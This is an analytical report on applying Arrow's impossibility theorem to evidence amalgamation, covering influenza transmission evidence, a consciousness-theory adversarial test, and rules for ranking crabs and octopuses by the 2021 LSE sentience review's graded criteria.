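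The government could reply that the criteria deserve different weights in different comparisons. Nerve anatomy may be a better guide when comparing two kinds of crab than when comparing a crab with an octopus, whose brain evolved separately. Dropping neutrality for this reason would avoid Morreau's theorem, though not Arrow's if the anatomical ranking is still open. But to set the weights, the government would need to know how reliably anatomy indicates sentience in each comparison, which nobody can yet check.

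## Combining different kinds of evidence on how influenza spreads

Influenza might spread through direct contact between people, on large droplets from coughs and sneezes, or on tiny particles that travel long distances through the air. Researchers can study outbreak patterns, run controlled experiments on animals, build mathematical models and ask doctors what they have seen, but these kinds of evidence do not all favour the same hypothesis. In *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, the philosopher of science Stegenga (2011) used this case to introduce the problem of combining evidence. He treated each kind of evidence as a voter that ranks the hypotheses by how well it supports them, and proved a version of Arrow's theorem for rules that combine the rankings.

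Stegenga described a three-way cycle using letters, without saying how the influenza evidence ranks the hypotheses. The invented rankings below follow his pattern.

| Support for the hypothesis | Outbreak patterns | Animal experiments | Mathematical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Contact | Droplet | Airborne |
| Middle | Droplet | Airborne | Contact |
| Weakest | Airborne | Contact | Droplet |

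In pairwise votes, contact beats droplet, droplet beats airborne, and airborne beats contact, so the votes do not produce a ranking. Adding clinical experience may not solve this. Suppose doctors' experience favours droplet, then contact, then airborne. Contact now ties with both droplet and airborne, at two votes each, but droplet beats airborne by three to one. This is not a ranking either, because two hypotheses that tie with a third should also tie with each other.

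Stegenga uses Arrow's conditions but renames and rearranges some of them. He calls weak Pareto "unanimity", builds unrestricted domain into the definition of a rule, and lists the requirement of a proper ranking as a separate condition. With at least two kinds of evidence and three hypotheses, no rule meets all the conditions.

Stegenga could think of no reason to restrict the domain except a wish to avoid the theorem. Morreau's point about fixed criteria is not a reason to restrict it here, since outbreaks and experiments could have turned out differently. Stegenga based non-dictatorship on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should use all the evidence they have. Someone who relies on animal experiments alone may accept a hypothesis that outbreak data would have refuted.

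Stegenga was less sure of weak Pareto. In his example, a hospital's chief of medicine hears from one doctor that a patient is getting drug X and from another that the same patient is getting drug Y. Either drug alone helps such patients, but the chief knows that the two together destroy the kidneys, so the combined evidence suggests that the patient will die. He noted that the chief's knowledge of the interaction may count as a third piece of evidence, in which case the evidence was never unanimous.

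### Why Stegenga used only rankings

The theorem does not apply to a rule that also uses the strength of the evidence. Common measures of strength depend on the likelihood, which is the probability of finding the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Researchers can sometimes calculate it exactly. If a hypothesis logically implies the evidence, the likelihood is 1. If the hypothesis describes the contents of an urn, they can calculate the likelihood of drawing three red balls with simple arithmetic.

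It is much harder to say how probable last winter's outbreaks would have been if influenza spread by droplets. Stegenga argued that researchers have to weigh the data's quality, relevance, plausibility and agreement with other findings, and that they can do this in conflicting but equally rational ways. In many cases, then, the likelihood has no definite value. Researchers may still be able to tell that the outbreaks support droplet spread better than airborne spread, and Stegenga thought a rule for combining evidence should work with the judgments they can supply.

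He acknowledged a gap in this argument. Exact strengths are often unavailable, but researchers might still have something more precise than a ranking.

### Lehtinen's reply

The philosopher Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replied that a theorem about rankings directs attention to the wrong problem. In his view, what matters is how strongly each kind of evidence supports each hypothesis, how reliable its source is, and how relevant it is to the question. The table shows scores he invented for an abstract example, with influenza labels added. Each column has the same order as in the cycle above.

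| Hypothesis | Outbreak patterns | Animal experiments | Mathematical models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Droplet | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Airborne | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

If the three sources are equally reliable, droplet has the highest total, because the outbreak data support it almost as strongly as they support contact, and the animal experiments support it strongly. If instead the models are extremely reliable and the other two sources are poor, so that the models get a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, airborne scores 1.03, contact 0.20 and droplet 0.19. The rankings form a cycle in both cases, but the cycle no longer prevents a conclusion.

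One objection to counting the strength of preferences in elections is that it rewards fanatics. Lehtinen answered that when evidence is combined, the counterpart of a fanatic is a source with strong or reliable results, which ought to count for more. He also objected that Stegenga's defence of independence supports a different condition from Arrow's. Arrow's condition concerns a fixed set of options whose rankings change, whereas Stegenga had argued that adding a silly hypothesis, such as a "blue cheese" model of the solar system, should not reverse the order of two serious ones.

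Lehtinen thought that researchers always know something about weights. Anyone who includes animal experiments and leaves out horoscopes has given the experiments some weight and the horoscopes none. This is true, but weights can resolve the cycle in the first influenza table without creating a dictator only if the rule also uses information about strength. Suppose the rule compares each pair of hypotheses by adding up the weights of the kinds of evidence that favor each one. The cycle remains if every kind has less than half the total weight, and any kind with more than half decides every comparison, which makes it a dictator.

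His point about how much cycles matter in practice is stronger. Scientists can re-examine a source of evidence, whereas an election records each voter's preferences only once. They also choose which kinds of evidence to include, and adding or removing one can make a cycle disappear. The choice of evidence may therefore matter more than the rule for combining it.

### When nobody can measure strength

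When researchers know how strong the evidence is, Lehtinen is right that they should not discard that information to fit Arrow's framework. When they cannot compare the sources, he advised them not to combine the evidence. He thereby conceded much of what Stegenga claimed about such cases. His advice is reasonable for a scientist who can wait for better data, but less useful to a hospital that must decide before winter whether to spend its money on handwashing, masks or ventilation.

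A number that looks like a measure of the strength of evidence may not be one. In *No evidence amalgamation without evidence measurement*, Vieland and Chang (2018) examined the p value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Many scientists treat a small p value as strong evidence of an effect. If two independent studies were combined by multiplying their p values, the second study could never weaken the evidence, whatever it found, because the product can't be larger than either p value. Vieland and Chang argued that standard methods of combining p values also don't meaningfully measure total strength, even for repeated trials of the same drug. Lehtinen's use of scores assumes that this problem is solved for sources as different as outbreaks and animal experiments. He acknowledged that results from different sources come in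 forms that are hard to compare, and considered this a more serious difficulty than cycles.

Rough limits on the strength of each kind of evidence are sometimes enough to show which hypothesis the combined evidence supports. Suppose researchers agree, to use invented figures, that the animal results are at least ten times as probable if influenza spreads by droplets as if it spreads by contact, and that the outbreak data and the model results are each at most twice as probable if it spreads by contact as if it spreads by droplets. If the errors in the three sources are independent, the combined evidence is at least 10 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.5 times as probable if influenza spreads by droplets. It therefore supports droplets over contact, even though two of the three sources support contact and nobody knows an exact likelihood.

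If researchers knew only that the animal results were at least twice as probable under the droplet hypothesis, these limits would not determine which hypothesis ranks higher. They could leave that pair unranked and still rank others, although Arrow's framework does not allow such gaps. Stegenga's theorem is therefore most troubling where researchers cannot agree even on rough limits and still need a complete ranking.

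Another approach uses only the answer each method favours. Fletcher, Landes and Poellinger, in *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences*, describe a result by Heesen and colleagues, who studied how the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois estimated the incomes of Black American households. Du Bois had four methods, including interviews and judging by the appearance of the home. In Heesen and colleagues' model, a researcher with at least three methods is more likely to be right by believing what most of them find, and breaking ties at random, than by relying on one. In the three-way influenza cycle, however, each source favours a different hypothesis, so this strategy means picking one at random.

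### Evidence for one fact or parts of a whole

Lehtinen thought Okasha's argument about choosing theories was stronger than Stegenga's about evidence, because people never agree on how to weight Kuhn's criteria. Another reason for the difference is that these criteria are partly goals in themselves. Some scientists would want a simple theory even if simplicity were no guide to truth, so two scientists can disagree about how much accuracy to give up for simplicity without disagreeing about any fact. But someone who asks whether a crab is sentient cares about wound-tending only because it may indicate pain, and how strongly it indicates pain is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer.

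Signs of sentience can therefore be compared on one scale, the probability that the animal is sentient. An assessor can express the strength of each sign as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the animal is sentient than if it is not. A ratio of 3 means the same for wound-tending as for learning. If the assessor knew all the ratios, how much the signs overlap, and how probable sentience was before considering them, they could calculate a probability of sentience for each animal. Because these probabilities are numbers, ranking the animals by them cannot produce a cycle.

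This method breaks Arrow's independence condition. Suppose the beetle already ranks above the snail on learning, and new experiments make the beetle's evidence on that criterion much stronger. The beetle's overall probability could then overtake the snail's, although every criterion still ranks the two as before. But a finding about worms would change their order only if it also changed what we can infer from the signs about beetles and snails. The method therefore keeps much of what makes independence attractive, but it uses more information than rankings.

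The common currency does not supply the ratios themselves, and Browning and Veit's argument implies that nobody can yet measure them directly. Like the influenza researchers, an assessor may therefore have to rely on rough limits. For example, if an animal kept tending its wounds after losing its brain, most assessors would agree that wound-tending was weak evidence of pain in that animal.

The common currency also doesn't help rank animals by how sentient they are if sentience has several dimensions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes a movement towards assessing animals on several features separately instead of placing them on one scale. It also notes that liking something and wanting it can depend on different chemicals and regions in the brain, so even good feelings may not form a single quantity.

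Suppose researchers somehow learned exactly how three animals compare on three dimensions of feeling:

- intensity of pain: snail, beetle, worm
- intensity of pleasure: beetle, worm, snail
- duration of feelings: worm, snail, beetle

These invented rankings form a cycle, and no experiment could remove it, because the researchers already know all the relevant facts. To say which animal is the most sentient overall, someone would have to decide how to weigh the intensity of pain against its duration. The dimensions are parts of what the assessor wants to compare, as accuracy and simplicity are parts of what scientists want from a theory. An assessor with no meaningful way to weigh the dimensions against each other could report the three results separately, without an overall ranking.

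The yes-or-no question is easier, because an animal that feels pain but no pleasure is still sentient. An assessor can estimate the probability of pain from one set of signs and the probability of pleasure from another, then estimate the probability that the animal feels at least one of them. A simple vote among all the signs could be misleading. If wound-tending indicates pain and play indicates pleasure, an animal that never plays would get a vote against sentience, even though the absence of play may not be evidence about its capacity for pain.

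### A test of two theories of consciousness

Assessors often choose and weight signs of sentience according to theories of consciousness, and different kinds of evidence bear on those too. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a network of brain areas amplifies and broadcasts it, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a major part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole, and its supporters expect the main network to lie towards the back of the brain.

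*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct test of the two theories by the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

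The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each image faced forward, left or right and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object, so the researchers could check whether brain activity depended on an image's relevance to the task. The researchers scanned blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, measured magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 with epilepsy.

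| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Prefrontal activity revealed the category of an image but little or nothing about its orientation | Activity at the back revealed both |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Supporters predicted prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears, but the second burst was missing | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, as supporters predicted |
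| Which areas synchronise? | The planned analysis did not find the predicted brief link between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas | The planned analysis did not find the predicted lasting link within the back of the brain |

Using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, computer programs could tell with over 95 per cent accuracy whether a person was seeing a face or an object. They were about 70 per cent accurate with prefrontal recordings, where guessing would give 50. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both predicted bursts of activity. At the back of the brain, activity at 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image lasted. This met the agreed standard for integrated information theory, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still in view. An exploratory analysis of connections between areas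 agreed better with workspace theory.

Ferrante and colleagues did not rank the theories, and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. One could derive rankings from the table. Integrated information theory did better on the first two questions, and neither theory passed on the third, so a vote by question would favour it. Arrow's theorem does not rule out such a vote, because there are only two theories. But the vote would give all three questions equal weight, and the researchers did not. The first prediction was not critical for integrated information theory, while the missing synchrony was the most direct challenge to it.

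Ranking the theories by recording method would be harder. Blood flow changes too slowly to test the predictions about timing, and the magnetic recordings matched neither theory's prediction about how the brain maintains an image. The support for integrated information theory on that question therefore came from the electrodes. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, by members of the same project, explains that each method used separate groups of participants. The peculiarities of one group could not affect all three sets of results, but a fault in the task could, because everyone did the same one.

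Arrow's theorem could become relevant if assessors added a third theory, such as recurrent processing theory, which attributes conscious vision to feedback within the visual areas. Like integrated information theory, it predicts that the back of the brain holds the content of experience, so the first question does not separate the two. It does not share the prediction about lasting synchrony, so the failure of that prediction does not count against it in the same way. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that an experiment can decide between theories only where they make opposing predictions. Rankings of three or more theories would therefore contain many ties and gaps.

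The study does report some strengths of evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are under one statistical model than under another. The electrode data gave a factor of about 19,400 for the claim that adding prefrontal activity does not help to distinguish faces from objects, but this result fits both theories, so it gives no reason to prefer either. For the missing second burst, the factors were above 3 at every prefrontal electrode, but they compare statistical models of the activity at an electrode and do not directly measure the evidence against workspace theory.

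Measuring that requires estimating how probable the missing burst would be if workspace theory were true. That probability depends on how closely the theory is tied to the proposed brain mechanism, which supporters could change while keeping the central idea. Integrated information theory raises the same difficulty. The electrode study had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so it could have missed the predicted synchrony. Supporters have also suggested that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies than they predicted. Both cases illustrate the problem Stegenga described, that reasonable people can assign very different likelihoods to the same evidence.

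The study's original plan, set out by Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, was to use Bayesian statistics to assess how likely the theories were across all the analyses and recording methods. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall figure. They called instead for a formal framework that would account for how central each prediction is to its theory and how large the measurement errors are. The study therefore tested particular predictions, but it provided neither a complete ranking of theories by each kind of evidence nor a measure of the total support for either theory. A method of combining results will be needed more as other kinds of evidence arrive. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of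 consciousness*, plan to test the same theories in mice and non-human primates.

Even a clear winner would leave much of the question of sentience open, because the experiment studied seeing rather than feeling good or bad. This gap is common. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined a selection of experiments relevant to theories of consciousness, and in their main count they found none in which the experience was pleasant or unpleasant. By their most generous count, 6 of 57 entries qualified.

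## Counting and grading criteria in the 2021 review of crabs and octopuses

In 2021 the UK government was considering whether its animal welfare laws should cover two groups of invertebrates, the cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and the decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). It commissioned a review from a team at the London School of Economics led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, judged more than 300 scientific studies against eight criteria:

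1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those brain regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they relieved pain.
5. It weighs the risk of harm against the chance of a reward, and does so flexibly.
6. It protects an injured part of its body flexibly, for example by tending or guarding the wound.
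7. It learns to associate harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values painkillers or anaesthetics, for example by learning to prefer a place where it can get them.

The team adapted a list of seven criteria from 1991, some of which it considered too easy to satisfy. A person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before feeling any pain, so a similar reflex in a crab would be poor evidence of pain. The new behavioural criteria therefore describe behaviour that a reflex alone is unlikely to produce. According to Birch and colleagues, laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any.

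The reviewers graded how confident they were that each group of animals meets each criterion. "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means the reviewers are convinced, although some room for doubt remains. "Medium" means they have concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" means there is little evidence either way, and "very low" means the evidence is seriously inadequate or missing. A low grade therefore does not mean that the animals fail the criterion. The table abbreviates the grades as VH, H, M, L and VL, and its last column counts the criteria graded high or very high.

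| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | VH | VH | H | H | M | VH | VH | H | 7 |
| Cuttlefish | H | VH | H | L | M | M | VH | L | 4 |
| Squid | H | VH | H | L | M | L | H | L | 4 |
| Nautiluses | H | L | L | L | L | L | M | VL | 1 |
| True crabs | H | VH | L | VH | L | VH | H | VL | 5 |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | H | VH | L | L | M | H | L | VL | 3 |
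| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | H | VH | L | VH | L | L | M | VL | 3 |
| Spiny lobsters | H | VH | L | L | L | L | M | VL | 2 |
| Caridean shrimps | H | VH | L | M | L | M | L | VL | 2 |
| Penaeid shrimps | H | L | L | M | L | L | L | VL | 1 |

The number of criteria satisfied determines the overall grade. Satisfying seven or eight counts as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence, and two as some evidence. If an animal satisfies one or none, sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good research has shown that it fails the rest. Each grade comes with advice on legal protection or further research. *Defending and refining the Birch et al 2021 precautionary framework* notes that earlier frameworks rarely linked evidence to recommendations for precaution.

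The evidence of sentience is thus very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. Caridean shrimps reach only "some evidence", but the foreword and the closing chapter contradict this grade by listing them among the animals with substantial evidence. For penaeid shrimps, which include the main farmed species, sentience is unknown. The reviewers still recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, and the government extended its sentience bill to both groups that November, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports.

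### Why counting never produces a cycle

Birch and colleagues did not discuss Arrow's theorem, which this report applies to their method. If an animal counts as meeting a criterion only when it is graded "high" or above, each criterion sorts the animals into two tiers and ranks all those that meet it above all those that do not.

Under this assumption, counting criteria gives the same result as majority voting on each pair. For example, cuttlefish and true crabs both meet criteria 1, 2 and 7 and both miss criteria 5 and 8, so those five criteria don't favour either. Only cuttlefish meet criterion 3, and only true crabs meet criteria 4 and 6. True crabs therefore win the vote by two to one and the count by five to four. Criteria that both animals meet add the same amount to each count, so the difference between the counts always equals the margin of the vote. Majority voting thus ranks animals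 in the order of their counts and cannot produce a cycle.

The ranking by count also meets Arrow's other conditions:

- **Independence:** The difference between two counts depends only on which criteria favour one animal and which favour the other, so a third animal cannot affect it.
- **Weak Pareto:** An animal that is strictly better on every criterion meets all eight while its rival meets none, so it wins by eight to nil.
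- **Non-dictatorship:** If one criterion favours the crab and another favours the squid, they cancel out. No criterion always gets its way.

Counting is the only rule that meets these conditions and also treats the criteria and ties even-handedly. Maniquet and Mongin (2014) proved this in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* for elections in which each voter approves or disapproves of each candidate. They required independence and weak Pareto and added two conditions: the result doesn't depend on which voter cast which ballot, and two candidates tie overall if every voter ranks them equal. Someone who thinks that some criteria deserve more weight would reject the first added condition. A weighted count still meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, as long as no criterion outweighs all the others combined.

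Counting does not meet the condition of unrestricted domain, because a yes-or-no criterion allows only seven of the 13 possible rankings of three animals. It can put one animal above the other two, put two above the third, or leave all three level. It cannot rank a snail above a beetle and the beetle above a worm. Each criterion in the invented example of a majority cycle ranked its three animals on three levels in this way, and the proof of Arrow's theorem needs such rankings to extend a group's power from one pair to another.

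The review's overall grades, however, can break independence in Arrow's sense, because they group several counts together. An animal that meets six criteria and one that meets five both have "strong" evidence. If both then turn out to meet one more criterion, the first rises to "very strong" and the second stays at "strong". They are no longer tied, although every criterion orders them as before. The change is reasonable enough, since it reflects how much evidence there is for each animal, which a ranking of the two cannot show. It also does not depend on any third animal.

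Maniquet and Mongin showed that if the result, like each criterion, may have only two tiers, any rule that meets independence and weak Pareto has a dictator. An invented example shows how a counting rule breaches independence. The rule puts the animals that meet the most criteria in the upper tier and all others in the lower one. A crab meets only the learning criterion, a snail meets only the wound-tending criterion, and a worm meets neither, so the crab and the snail share the upper tier. Then an experiment shows that snails learn too. Now only the snail is in the upper tier, and the crab drops to the worm's level, although nobody has discovered anything about crabs or worms.

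### Criteria that overlap

Counting treats each criterion as a separate point, but criterion 3 presupposes criteria 1 and 2, because an animal cannot have pathways from its nociceptors to integrative brain regions without having both. High confidence in criterion 3 therefore gives an animal at least three points, which is enough for "substantial evidence" even if nobody has studied its behaviour. Cuttlefish and squid get three of their four points this way and the fourth from learning. True crabs get two points for having nociceptors and integrative brain regions, with little evidence about the connection between them.

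One could treat the whole pathway as a single criterion, which an animal meets only if it has the connection. Octopuses would then score five, true crabs three, cuttlefish and squid two each, and hermit crabs and clawed lobsters one each. The order of these groups would not change, but the cut-offs of three, five and seven would no longer make sense, since they are based on eight separate criteria.

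Two criteria can also depend on the same experiment. The biologist Robyn Crook injected eight pygmy octopuses in one arm with dilute acid and seven others with salt water, and confined each animal in the chamber it had liked best. The octopuses that had received acid later avoided that chamber. When Crook gave them the anaesthetic lidocaine in a different chamber, they came to prefer that one. The octopuses injected with salt water did not change their preferences in either case. Crook also recorded nerve signals passing from the arm towards the brain, and lidocaine stopped these signals.

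This 2021 study is the only evidence that octopuses meet criterion 8, and Birch and colleagues also used it for criteria 3 and 4. If it failed to replicate, octopuses would lose at least one point and drop from "very strong" to "strong". Criteria 4 and 8 are also related because both concern drugs that relieve pain. In the review's foreword, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asks whether these two criteria tend to be met together. Irvine (2022) examines such dependencies among the eight criteria in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*.

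Two points that depend on the same fact provide less evidence than two that depend on different facts, so overlap between criteria makes the count a worse measure of the evidence, though it does not create cycles.

### What the cut-off hides

Counting avoids cycles only after the cut-off has reduced the five grades to two, which discards information. Suppose one animal has a medium grade on all eight criteria and another has a low grade on all eight. If the cut-off is "high", both have a count of zero. The first animal has a higher grade on every criterion, so if the criteria rank animals by their full grades, the tie violates weak Pareto.

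The choice of bar can also reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with four criteria:

| | Grades | Count at "high" | Count at "medium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal A | High, high, low, low | 2 | 2 |
| Animal B | Medium, medium, medium, medium | 0 | 4 |

In the review, too, the ranking of true crabs and cuttlefish depends on the required grade. When it is "high", true crabs meet five criteria and cuttlefish four. If "medium" were enough, cuttlefish would meet six and true crabs five, because cuttlefish have medium grades on trade-offs and wound protection, while true crabs have no medium grades. If "very high" were required, true crabs would meet three and cuttlefish two.

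If "medium" confidence were enough, the count for caridean shrimps would also rise, from two to four. That would give them substantial evidence and put them level with hermit crabs and clawed lobsters. Whether "medium" should be enough depends on how bad it would be to credit an animal with a sign of sentience it lacks, compared with overlooking one it has, and the studies of shrimps don't determine that.

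Birch and colleagues called their scheme a rule of thumb and asked users to consider the whole picture, including the differences between the criteria. Someone who follows that advice would treat an animal with eight medium grades differently from one with eight low grades. But then the count alone would no longer determine the result, and two careful assessors could disagree about how far to depart from it.

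### Majority voting with all five grades

An assessor could keep the five grades and compare the animals in pairs, counting each criterion as a vote for the animal with the higher grade. A medium grade would then beat a low one. But cycles would become possible again, because a criterion could now put three animals on three different levels.

In a study of language models, Gordienko and colleagues showed how often such cycles occur in practice. They also describe three patterns that rule out cycles, which they chose because Sen's more general condition is hard to interpret.

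The best known is single-peakedness. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and, on each side of it, ranks options lower the further away they are. Gordienko and colleagues found an example when comparing language models on questions about human ageing. A newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by an older version and then GPT-3.5. The order for speed was the reverse. The older GPT-4 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-3.5 and then the newer GPT-4. All three rankings are single-peaked on a line running from the newer GPT-4 through the older one to GPT-3.5. Majority voting put the older GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 last.

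The second pattern, group separability, means that any set of options can be split into two groups so that every criterion ranks one group entirely above the other, though criteria may disagree about which group ranks higher. The third pattern is near-consensus, where any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of options. If the number of criteria is odd and there are no ties, each pattern guarantees that majority voting gives a proper ranking.

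The review's grades fit none of the three, as a check worked out here shows. It takes only three groups to see this:

| | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs (5) | Cuttlefish and hermit crabs tie | | True crabs |
| Wound protection (6) | True crabs | Hermit crabs | Cuttlefish |
| Learning (7) | Cuttlefish | True crabs | Hermit crabs |

The profile is not single-peaked, because each of these three animals comes last under one criterion. In a single-peaked profile, one of them would lie between the other two on the line, and no criterion would rank it last. Near-consensus also fails, because the criteria for wound protection and learning give different rankings for two pairs, cuttlefish against true crabs and cuttlefish against hermit crabs.

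Group separability would require one animal that always comes first or last. Cuttlefish are the only remaining candidate, and ties rule them out. They tie with hermit crabs for first place on trade-offs and for last place on criterion 4. Gordienko and colleagues break ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. If cuttlefish come before hermit crabs in that order, they land in the middle on criterion 4, and if they come after, they land in the middle on trade-offs.

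The three patterns are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority ranking, so data that fail the test may still have no cycle. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection used to compare machine-learning methods. Only four fitted one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. The next step is therefore to run the vote and check for a cycle.

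The review's ten groups form 45 pairs. Running all 45 votes on the full grades produces no cycle, and the ties are consistent too. The order is:

1. octopuses
2. cuttlefish
3. squid
4. true crabs
5. hermit crabs, tied with clawed lobsters and crayfish
6. caridean shrimps
7. spiny lobsters
8. nautiluses, tied with penaeid shrimps

So these grades would have allowed a majority ranking without any cut-off. But a government that adopted the method in advance would have no guarantee that the grades for the next set of animals would also allow one. With an even number of criteria, ties can prevent a consistent ranking even when there is no cycle.

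Cuttlefish and squid now rank above true crabs, whereas the count put them below. The result for squid depends on a small difference in grades. Squid beat true crabs by three votes to two, and one of the three comes from criterion 8, where squid have a low grade and true crabs a very low one. Both grades mean that there is hardly any evidence, and treating them as equal would produce a tie.

Gordienko and colleagues advise testing a ranking for this kind of sensitivity. They recalculated their measures on random resamples of the test questions. The model that had beaten all others still did so in 87.1 per cent of the samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6 per cent.

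Majority voting also ignores the size of a lead. Cuttlefish lead true crabs on four criteria and trail on two, but three of their four leads are by a single grade. True crabs lead by three grades on responses to painkillers and by two on wound protection.

### Adding up the grades

A rule that uses the grades themselves can account for the size of a lead. *Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts* (Gaertner and Wüthrich, 2015) proposed such a rule for choosing between scientific theories. A scientist gives each theory a verdict on each criterion, from "insufficient" to "very high". The verdicts are worth one to five points, and the theory with the highest total wins.

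The rule meets versions of Arrow's conditions that Gaertner and Wüthrich restated for scores. It works for any combination of scores, ranks one theory above another when every criterion does, and has no dictator. Independence now means that the order of two theories depends only on their own scores. This is weaker than Arrow's condition, since a change in the gap between two theories' scores may alter the result even if their ranking on each criterion stays the same. A third theory still doesn't affect the order of the other two, provided that it doesn't change their scores.

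Two requirements single out this rule. The first is that a theory ranks strictly higher than another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The second is that equal and opposite leads cancel out. If one theory leads by two points on accuracy and trails by two on simplicity, these criteria together favour neither. The second requirement makes sense only if a point is worth the same on every criterion and at every level of the scale.

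With five points for "very high" down to one for "very low", the rule gives octopuses 35 points in the review, and cuttlefish and true crabs 28 each. The tie depends on the assumption that the grades are equally spaced. Cuttlefish have two grades each of very high, high, medium and low. True crabs have three very high grades, two high, two low and one very low. Once the shared grades are cancelled, cuttlefish have two mediums left, and true crabs have a very high and a very low. True crabs would score higher if "very high" were worth six points, and cuttlefish would score higher if "very low" were worth zero.

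The number of grades can also change the result. In an example from Gaertner and Wüthrich, two scientists, Anna and Peter, agree that one theory is better on the first of three criteria and a second theory is better on the other two. Anna has three grades. She grades the first theory "high" on the criterion it wins and the second "sufficient" on the two it wins, so both total five points. Peter has only two grades, "high" and "insufficient", so he has to grade the better theory "high" on every criterion. The second theory then wins by five points to four. The cut-off in the review has the same effect as Peter's scale.

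### Taking the middle grade

Boyer-Kassem objects that such point values have no justification beyond stipulation. The method he used to compare Ptolemy with Copernicus needs only the order of the grades. It is called Majority Judgment, and the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed it for ranking wines and political candidates. With eight grades, the middle ones, which it compares first, are the fourth and fifth:

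- Cuttlefish: very high, very high, high, **high, medium**, medium, low, low
- True crabs: very high, very high, very high, **high, high**, low, low, very low

True crabs rank higher because the fourth grades are equal and their fifth grade is better. If the fifth grades had also been equal, the comparison would have moved outwards from these two middle grades to the third and sixth.

Boyer-Kassem sets out eight axioms for rules of this kind. They require a rule to take grades as input and accept any combination of them. Relabelling the criteria or the options must make no difference, and a better grade must help an option. The result must be a complete ranking without cycles, and adding or removing a third option must not change the order of the other two. Infinitely many rules, including adding up points, satisfy all eight axioms, whereas no rule for combining rankings satisfies all of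 Arrow's conditions.

To choose among them, Boyer-Kassem adds a ninth axiom about errors. Suppose that true crabs rank above cuttlefish overall, although cuttlefish have the higher grade for learning. Under the axiom, exaggerating this difference in learning grades must not raise the overall grade of cuttlefish or lower that of true crabs. No rule satisfies all nine axioms for every pair of options. If the ninth applies only to "polarised" pairs, Majority Judgment is the only rule that satisfies them all. A pair is polarised if, across the criteria, the higher one option's grade is, the lower the other's is.

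The practical advantage of comparing middle grades is that one mistaken grade often makes no difference. If true crabs deserved only a high grade for their responses to painkillers, their total would fall to 27 points and they would lose to cuttlefish under the scoring rule, but their two middle grades would both still be high. For the same reason, comparing middle grades can fail to reflect real discoveries. If the evidence that cuttlefish value painkillers rose from low to medium, their middle grades would not change, even though Birch and colleagues regard this criterion as particularly compelling.

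The methods disagree about cuttlefish and true crabs even though they all start from the same 16 grades:

| Method | Cuttlefish | True crabs | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria graded very high | 2 | 3 | True crabs |
| Criteria graded high or better | 4 | 5 | True crabs |
| Criteria graded medium or better | 6 | 5 | Cuttlefish |
| Majority vote on full grades | 4 | 2 | Cuttlefish |
| Total points | 28 | 28 | Tie |
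| Middle grades | High, medium | High, high | True crabs |

All six rules produce a proper ranking of the ten groups, so Arrow's theorem is no obstacle here. The difficulty is closer to Kuhn's, in that several rules are acceptable and the evidence does not determine which one to use. All six rank octopuses first.

### Whether "high" means the same on every criterion

Adding points and taking the middle grade both assume that a grade means the same on every criterion. Gaertner and Wüthrich accept that the requirements for a grade can differ between criteria. A theory might need precise predictions to count as highly accurate and a short equation to count as highly simple. But they also write that "sufficient means sufficient", by which they mean that a grade, once earned, must have the same meaning on every criterion.

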